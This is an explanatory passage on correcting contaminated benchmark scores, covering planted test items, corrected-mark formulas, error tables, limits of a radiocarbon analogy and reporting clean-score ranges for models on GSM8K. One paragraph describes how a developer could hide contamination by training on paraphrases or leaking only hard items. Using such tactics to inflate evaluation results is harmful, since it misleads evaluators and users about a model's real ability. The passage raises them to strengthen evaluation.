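A developer could plant test items in the training data and use them much as a laboratory uses shale and apple peel. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers deliberately train on some test items, chosen at random and repeated a known number of times. The developer can then measure how the model's familiarity with these items differs from its familiarity with unseen ones, and use the difference to estimate the probability *q* that the model was trained on any other given item.

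Another language model's confidence in the right answer helps to estimate *r*, the probability that the model would have answered correctly without exposure. Each item then gets a corrected mark:

**corrected mark = qr + (1 − q)y**

Here *y* is 1 if the model answered correctly and 0 if it didn't. An item that looks unseen keeps its observed mark, and an item that looks seen gets the predicted one. The corrected score is the average of these marks.

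Wei and colleagues tested this on a pair of models from the Hubble project, each with 8 billion parameters. The developers had trained both the same way, except that one model's data also contained test items, repeated between one and 256 times, so the clean score is known. The researchers drew many samples of 500 MMLU items, of which the contaminated model had seen 30%. The table gives the typical error in points, with the items leaked at random or chosen by difficulty.

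| Leaked items | No correction | Giving little weight to items that look seen | Corrected marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, one copy | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Random, 16 copies | 6.4 | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| Random, 64 or 256 copies | 13.1 | 6.4 | 1.8 |
| Easy, 64 or 256 copies | 0.5 | 7.5 | 11.2 |
| Hard, 64 or 256 copies | 29.2 | 22.3 | 15.4 |

The corrected scores work very well when many copies of random items have leaked. They don't help with single copies, which are hard to detect but inflate scores only slightly.

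Non-random leaks cause much larger errors. Suppose 30 hard items in a test of 100 have leaked, and a clean model would get 40% of those and 80% of the others, for a score of 68%. The same model, if contaminated, gets all 30 leaked items right and scores 86%. Dropping the leaked items gives 80%, which is still 12 points too high because the remaining items are easier.

If the leaked items are easy, the model would have got most of them right anyway, so the uncorrected score is nearly accurate and correcting it makes it less so. This may be common, since *The Benchmark Ceiling* argues that easy items are more likely to leak verbatim than hard ones. An evaluator should find out which items leaked before deciding whether to correct the score.

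A developer can calibrate *q* with only about ten planted items, although estimating *r* takes several hundred clean ones. Planted Wikipedia passages worked nearly as well as planted MMLU items. For the heaviest random leak, giving less weight to suspicious items left an error of 5.5 points with the passages and 4.7 with the MMLU items. This comparison used a slightly different detector from the one in the table.

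Outsiders can't plant anything in a company's training data, so the developer has to cooperate. The experiment also covers only exact copies, and it uses the clean model's answers for unseen items, which leaves out any gain on them. Wei and colleagues regard such gains as part of generalisation, but the definition of inflation used here includes them.

### Where the comparison with a dirty sample fails

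The two mixing equations have the same form, but a laboratory can measure or control things that an evaluator usually can't.

| What the correction requires | Dirty sample | Exposed model |
|---|---|---|
| The contaminant's share | Known materials reveal it | Outsiders usually find only a minimum |
| The contaminant's value | Known materials reveal it | It varies with the number of copies, the model and the test settings |
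| No effect on the rest | Foreign carbon leaves the original carbon unchanged | Training on some items can raise or lower scores on others |
| Similar contamination across cases | Samples that go through the same procedure pick up similar amounts | Exposure differs between models, and between items in one model |

The last row matters most for a fixed reference. A laboratory can process a blank next to a sample and assume that both pick up about the same amount of foreign carbon. An evaluator can't assume that two models had the same exposure, even if they have the same training cutoff. Even for a single model, one item may have appeared 100 times in the training data and the next one never. A single value of *p* doesn't capture this difference, which has a large effect on the score. Exposure also has no independent record like the tree rings and air samples that let radiocarbon dating keep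 its 1950 reference.

Finally, a developer may train on a test deliberately, whereas stray carbon gets into a sample by accident. Xiao and Cheng note that an adversarial provider can evade all the usual kinds of detection. One way is to train on paraphrases, which made their Llama models look less contaminated than uncontaminated ones. A developer could also leak only the hardest items, and in that case Wei and colleagues' correction was still wrong by about 15 points. Corrections that assume random leaks are therefore least reliable for developers who deliberately hide contamination.

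### Reporting a range

Since no single corrected score is reliable, an evaluator can report the observed score with several ranges and state the assumptions each range requires. The table shows an example for ERNIE on GSM8K. Each clean-score row adds an assumption to those in the row above, except the last, which changes one of them.

| What to report | ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base on GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Test settings | Eight worked examples, one answer per problem |
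| Observed score | 91.2% ± 1.5 |
| Exposure | At least 80.1%, with no known maximum |
| Clean score if exposure never lowers a score | 0% to 91.2% |
| Clean score if, in addition, the undetected items were unseen and gained nothing from the leak | 17.2% to 91.2% |
| Clean score if, in addition, recited and undetected items are equally hard | About 86% ± 4 |
| The same, but with half of the undetected items also seen | About 80% |

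The evaluator should choose the assumptions for the last row before seeing the results, as Opoku and Banahene do in their audits. They use never-published questions to estimate how much rewording alone changes a model's score, then allow for the possibility that rewording affects the benchmark's questions differently. They fix several sizes for this allowance in advance and report the result for each, so nobody can pick the one that suits a conclusion.

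Their audits also show why a report should state the smallest effect the audit could reliably detect. With 200 GSM8K problems and 60 never-published ones, their full procedure detected a planted 10-point advantage only 5% of the time, so a report of "no contamination found" from such an audit would be very weak evidence that there was none.

A dated reference can narrow the ranges. An evaluator can use clean reference models to test whether the recited and undetected items are equally hard. If those models score 5 points higher on the recited items, the evaluator can adjust for the difference. The evaluator can also replace the undetected items with a sealed set, which the model will not have seen as long as the set has not leaked.

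Reporting ranges also changes what we can conclude from a ranking. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base scored 84.2% on GSM8K and recited only 0.8% of it. If the model hadn't seen the undetected items and the leak didn't help it answer them, its clean score is between 83.6% and 84.2%. ERNIE's range under the same assumptions is 17.2% to 91.2%, so we can't tell from these results which model is better at grade-school mathematics. Assuming equal difficulty narrows ERNIE's range to between 82% and 90%, which still includes DeepSeek's score.
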